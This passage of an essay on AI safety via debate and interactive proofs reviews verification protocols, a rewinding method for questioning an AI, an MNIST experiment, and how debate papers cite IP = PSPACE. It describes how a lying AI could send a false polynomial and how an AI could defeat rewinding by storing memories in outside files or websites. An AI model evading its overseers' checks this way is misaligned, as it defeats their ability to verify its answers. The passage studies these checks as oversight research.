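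For example, suppose the oracle squares its input modulo 101, and the computation's questions are 3 and then 5. G(z) = 2z + 1 gives these questions at z = 1 and z = 2, and the correct F(z) is (2z + 1)², which gives the answers 9 and 25. An AI claiming 26 for the second answer could send 4z² + 5z instead, which gives 9 and 26. If the verifier draws u = 10, then G(u) is 21 and the oracle returns 37, but the false polynomial gives 46. The false and correct polynomials agree only at z = 1, so checking a random point almost always reveals the false claim.

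In general, the number of points where a false F agrees with O(G(z)) is at most the number of questions times O's degree. For 1,000 questions, an oracle of degree 20 and a field with 2^128 elements, that is at most 20,000 points. One query is therefore enough to check all 1,000 answers, and a false answer survives the check with probability below one in 10^34.

This protocol needs the oracle's value at a random field element, such as the 21 in the example, so, like Shamir's, it doesn't work for people. Chen and colleagues suggest using it for databases, because a polynomial can represent any table of bits. But the verifier would need a trusted source for the polynomial's values. They see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

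### Restoring an AI to an earlier state

Fingerprints commit the AI to its answers before the verifier picks 20 studies. Without them, the AI could wait to hear which 20 were picked, answer truthfully about those, and put all of its false answers among the other 380.

Guan and colleagues prevent this without cryptography, relying on the fact that whoever oversees an AI can often control the computer it runs on. The verifier saves the AI's state as soon as the AI has worked out its answers. To read each answer, the verifier restores that saved state and asks for that answer alone.

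When the verifier asks about study 230, the AI therefore has no memory of a question about study 17. Its answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question. The answers it would give to all 400 possible questions form a single fixed list, even though nobody writes that list down. If the AI makes random choices, the saved state must also include its random numbers.

In the full protocol, the AI records every intermediate value of the computation and encodes the record with an error-correcting code. The verifier reads a few symbols of the encoding, restoring the AI each time, and uses polynomials and random challenges, including the sum-check method, to check that the record leads to the claimed result. It then takes a random sample of about 1.8/ε oracle questions (18 when ε is 0.1), recovers the AI's answers and compares them with the oracle's. The verifier accepts a false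 result with probability at most one third, and repeating the protocol lowers this probability as far as the verifier wants.

The guarantee holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power. Once the verifier has preprocessed the computation, its running time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. An honest AI needs time roughly proportional to the size of the original computation. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions at a time when AI is putting them under more scrutiny. They point to recent AI results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and to an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that assumes those results. (Chen and colleagues' protocols rely on hash functions and a problem about lattices, not on elliptic curves.)

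Robustness is still necessary, and the verifier must also be able to erase everything the AI could use to remember earlier questions. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. An agent that can write to an outside file or website could do this.

Cross-examination uses a similar device when it questions separate copies of a debater. Guan and colleagues prove that one rewindable prover is as powerful as several provers who cannot communicate, apart from some loss in error probability. The verifier can hold each prover's conversation with the same AI, restoring the AI's earlier state between conversations. Without an oracle, separated provers reach NEXP, so a rewindable AI does too. IP = PSPACE does not limit what such an AI can prove, because that theorem concerns a prover that remembers the whole conversation.

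### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Irving and colleagues had used the same images in a 2018 debate experiment where the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels. Guan and colleagues trained a similar classifier as the oracle. It identified the digit correctly from 59.4% of random six-pixel views.

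Each computation queried the classifier on many random views of one image and reported whether the classifier assigned a given digit to a majority of them. The number of views ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million). For a typical image, changing about 30% of the answers would not have affected the result, whatever the number of views. The verifier therefore needed a median of about 76 queries at every size to reduce the error to 2^−40. At the largest size, the computation itself made 840,000 times as many queries.

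The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than direct computation only above about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table. If each answer required a person or a large model, the number of queries would matter much more.

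The experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but gives little evidence about whether real oversight tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which at least an eighth of the votes could change without affecting the result. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated a majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the computations in this experiment did neither. The measurements also don't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state before every query.

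### When the person can make mistakes

Both projects require someone to write the task as a computation that consults people at specified points, and both treat the people's answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead makes the person the verifier and allows for mistakes in checking. The person asks a single AI for details and checks them, accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out.

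For the guarantee to hold, each check must have a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. Freivalds' test of a matrix product, for example, multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and passes a wrong product at most half the time. If a person also makes a mistake in 2% of these tests, a wrong product passes five in a row less than 4% of the time, while a correct one passes all five about 90% of the time. Adding tests catches more wrong products but also rejects more correct ones, so only so many are worth doing.

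Freivalds' test works because algebra makes an error anywhere in the product likely to show up. Checking random items directly is much less effective. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 50 requirements and a single conflict. Checking one requirement at random finds the conflict only 2% of the time, so it is quicker to check all 50.

Questioning a single AI without any such limit is a poor substitute for debate. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a single AI had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judges who questioned it were less accurate than judges of a debate. They have not yet tested their own protocol with people. They simulated it on difficult exam questions, using a second language model as the verifier. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but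 not for others.

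## How writing on debate cites the two theorems

A limited search of the web and research preprints found no text that plainly makes the mistake of saying debate reaches PSPACE because IP = PSPACE. Writers on debate usually cite the 2018 theorem for the PSPACE claim and mention Shamir's theorem as general motivation or as a contrast.

### The analogy in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues introduce the PSPACE result in their abstract with the words "In an analogy to complexity theory". They start the analogy with P, which they compare to tasks an AI can learn by imitation because a person can do them, such as labelling an image. They compare NP to tasks a person may be unable to do but can still recognise when done, such as making an unusual robot do a backflip.

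Their main illustration is a two-player game. If AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, proposes a move, only a player of similar strength can judge it. But a second copy can reply with a countermove, and the two can alternate moves until the game ends. "Even a novice player can judge this debate", they write, because the novice only has to count the score. This is alternation, with the winner determined by the rules of Go. The example is favourable to debate because the rules always identify the correct winner of a finished game, whereas people sometimes misjudge arguments.

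Some of the wording is strong for an analogy. In the introduction, Irving and colleagues say that PSPACE corresponds to "aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". At the end of the section with the proof, they warn that the comparison is only an analogy.

### Hubinger's list

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same idea to other proposals. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, sorted them by "what complexity class they are able to access under optimal play". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in it, a person limited to polynomial time can oversee training in such a way that any optimal model gives the right answers. His original list was:

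| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| EXP | Market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification and market making with pointers |

In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate an AI with help from other AIs trained in the same way. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another presents arguments meant to change that prediction. Pointers let a short message refer to a text of any length. R is the class of all problems that some program always solves, however long it takes. Each entry in the list is a lower bound. Hubinger later marked the list as out of date because the basic form of amplification turned out to reach EXP.

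For debate, Hubinger relies on the 2018 proof. His own proof that amplification reaches PSPACE uses neither alternation nor Shamir's method. In it, a person receives a snapshot of a machine's memory and has to say what answer the machine will eventually give. If the machine has stopped, the person reads off the answer. Otherwise the person works out the next snapshot and asks the AI the same question about it. Developers train the AI to give the person's answer. If training is perfect, the AI's answer for each snapshot matches its answer for the next, so its answer for the first snapshot is the correct answer read off at the end.

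This argument has no opponent, coin flips or polynomials, but it depends heavily on perfect training. In a computation of 2^20 steps, one wrong answer near the end would carry back through about a million snapshots. So we can't tell which mechanism a proposal uses just from knowing that it reaches PSPACE.

In the comments, one reader compared the two theorems. He read the debate proof as a game on a quantified formula, in which the debater with a winning strategy has to find it and use it. In an interactive proof, the prover instead convinces the verifier that a winning strategy exists. That sounded more powerful to him, yet both methods reach the same class. Hubinger replied that he understood the debate paper in the same way.

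### How OpenAI recruited Aaronson

IP = PSPACE played a part in early thinking about AI safety at OpenAI, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei had written the debate paper. In 2022 the company persuaded Scott Aaronson to spend a year working on AI safety. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, later in 2022, he described eight approaches to aligning a powerful AI, the fourth of which is debate. He credits it to Irving, Christiano and Amodei and, without citing a theorem, compares it to hearing physicists argue about wormholes. He can't tell whether to believe one physicist alone, but does a little better when several argue with each other.

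Aaronson's sixth approach is interactive proofs, where he mentions "famous theorems", including IP = PSPACE. He adds that "this was what the OpenAI people talked about" when they first approached him. The lecture includes a PSPACE theorem for a single prover but none for debate. Aaronson discusses the two approaches separately and never uses the theorem to support debate.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aaronson said OpenAI's case "rested heavily" on the hope of doing something like IP = PSPACE with a human as the verifier and an AI as the prover. He thought that Christiano, his former student, had helped convince the company that theoretical computer science mattered for alignment. If so, one of the people who proposed debate also encouraged interest in the single-prover theorem, which may be one reason the two ideas often appear together.

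In the interview, Aaronson explains Shamir's theorem with a superintelligent alien that visits Earth. The alien could beat everyone at chess, but that would show only that it plays better than we do. By answering a clever series of questions, it could also prove to us that White has a winning strategy, if that is true, even though we don't trust it. (As with checkers, the number of moves must have a limit.)

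The alien in the chess example does not need a strong opponent, whereas a finished game in the Go example is evidence about the opening move only if both players are strong. The chess example illustrates Shamir's theorem and the Go example the debate theorem.

Aaronson told Filan that he could never turn OpenAI's idea into "more than an analogy". Shamir's proof starts from a precise definition, such as the rules of chess, and rewrites it as polynomials. Aaronson asked, "What's the analog of that for the AI loving humanity?" The debate theorem doesn't need this rewriting because its judge can be a black box. But someone still has to judge the last statement correctly, so specifying what we want from an AI remains difficult.

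### Motivation first, contrast afterwards

The introduction to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* comes closest to mixing the two theorems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a correspondence between machine learning and interactive proofs, "as exemplified by the proposal for AI safety via debate". In the next paragraph they cite Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, as a celebrated example of a weak verifier checking a much stronger prover. A reader who stopped there could reasonably conclude that debate gets its power from Shamir's theorem.

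Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras rule this out in the next paragraph, writing that the main theorems about interactive proofs "are actually false" once computations can consult a black box. They then explain that efficient checking is still possible "by requiring that the provers compete". In their review of earlier work, they credit the PSPACE result for debate to the 2018 paper. They cite Shamir's theorem correctly both times, first as motivation and then as a contrast.

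The slides for a 2024 conference talk on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* do not mention IP = PSPACE. Their motivation from complexity theory is that the two debaters understand the whole tree of relevant information, while the "human verifies just one path down the tree". This describes the formula game, so the audience would have had little reason to think of the polynomials used to prove IP = PSPACE.

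### One name for both kinds of proof

Three papers from 2026 call debate a kind of interactive proof, and all three cite the 2018 paper for its power:

| Paper | Description of debate | Use of IP = PSPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "a model of interactive proofs" | As a contrast, because it fails with some oracles |
| Guan and colleagues | A "prominent example" of interactive proofs that work with any oracle | As a contrast, for the same reason |
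| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A "deterministic interactive proof model" | None in the introduction or the definition of debate |

None of these papers confuses the theorems, but the shared name may lead readers to an explanation of debate's power that none of the papers gives.

Chen and colleagues' account of debate's origins may add to this risk. They write that the wish for proofs that work with any oracle "has driven researchers to study" debate, and that a second prover restores what IP = PSPACE loses. This explains well why a second debater is useful, but Irving and colleagues introduce debate differently, as the next step after demonstrating a task and judging a finished answer. Chen and colleagues' account could also give the false impression that the debate theorem is a repaired form of Shamir's.

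Li and colleagues write that the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier was "already present" in the 1981 work on alternating machines. The terms "provers" and "verifier" came later, but they describe the same mathematics. The paper then separately discusses "more classical single-prover interactive proofs", a phrase that suggests debate is the newer kind of interactive proof, although alternation came first.

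### Are these classes the right measure?

Even a correctly cited theorem may not tell us much about AI. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that an AI, however capable, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, "let alone PSPACE-hard problems". (A problem is hard for a class if solving it efficiently would make every problem in the class efficiently solvable.) They rely on the widely held view that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical device. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They conclude that theories of debate should focus on learning.

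Lechner and colleagues correctly describe debate using alternating quantifiers. But the point about computing power applies equally to IP = PSPACE, because an honest prover in Shamir's protocol also has to solve PSPACE-hard problems.

A commenter on Hubinger's post had made a similar argument in 2020. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no machine can play debate optimally on those problems, and safety arguments that assume optimal play don't apply to any machine we could build. Another commenter replied that he had always taken the complexity classes as an analogy. He could solve any logical formula with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete. He couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. The classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, while people run out of time and patience at particular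 sizes. He still found it useful to know what a method would do at its optimum, just as he trusted a learning algorithm more if someone had proved it would succeed with unlimited resources.

Irving and colleagues come closest to a reply when they say they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, which concedes much of the objection about computing power. They add that, in theory, the limits could come only from the models' capacity and "our ability to train them", not from the judge's supervision. Doubly-efficient debate goes further by covering only problems that honest debaters can solve in polynomial time. But it assumes that the debaters can already predict human judgements or will learn to during training, and Lechner and colleagues want a theory of how that learning happens.

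In their model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing how the judge decides, only that the judge is one of a known set. After each debate they see the verdict, which may be wrong if they argued badly, but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of judges, opposed debaters cannot learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters can after a constant number of mistakes. A cooperating second debater still raises objections, but chooses them to lead the judge to the right conclusion.

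This is a problem for the hope that supervision need not be the limit. In these cases, the judge's verdicts could have taught the debaters the right answers, but the competition kept them from learning those answers. The result concerns specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show that training by debate usually fails this way.

Mistaken verdicts in debate can also do more damage than wrong labels do in standard models, where a learner sees the correct answer after each question. In those models, a small share of wrong labels eventually adds about one mistake per wrong label. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a debate problem that a learner can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in k debates, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. Each wrong verdict can therefore cause arbitrarily many mistakes,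 depending on the problem, even when the debaters cooperate.
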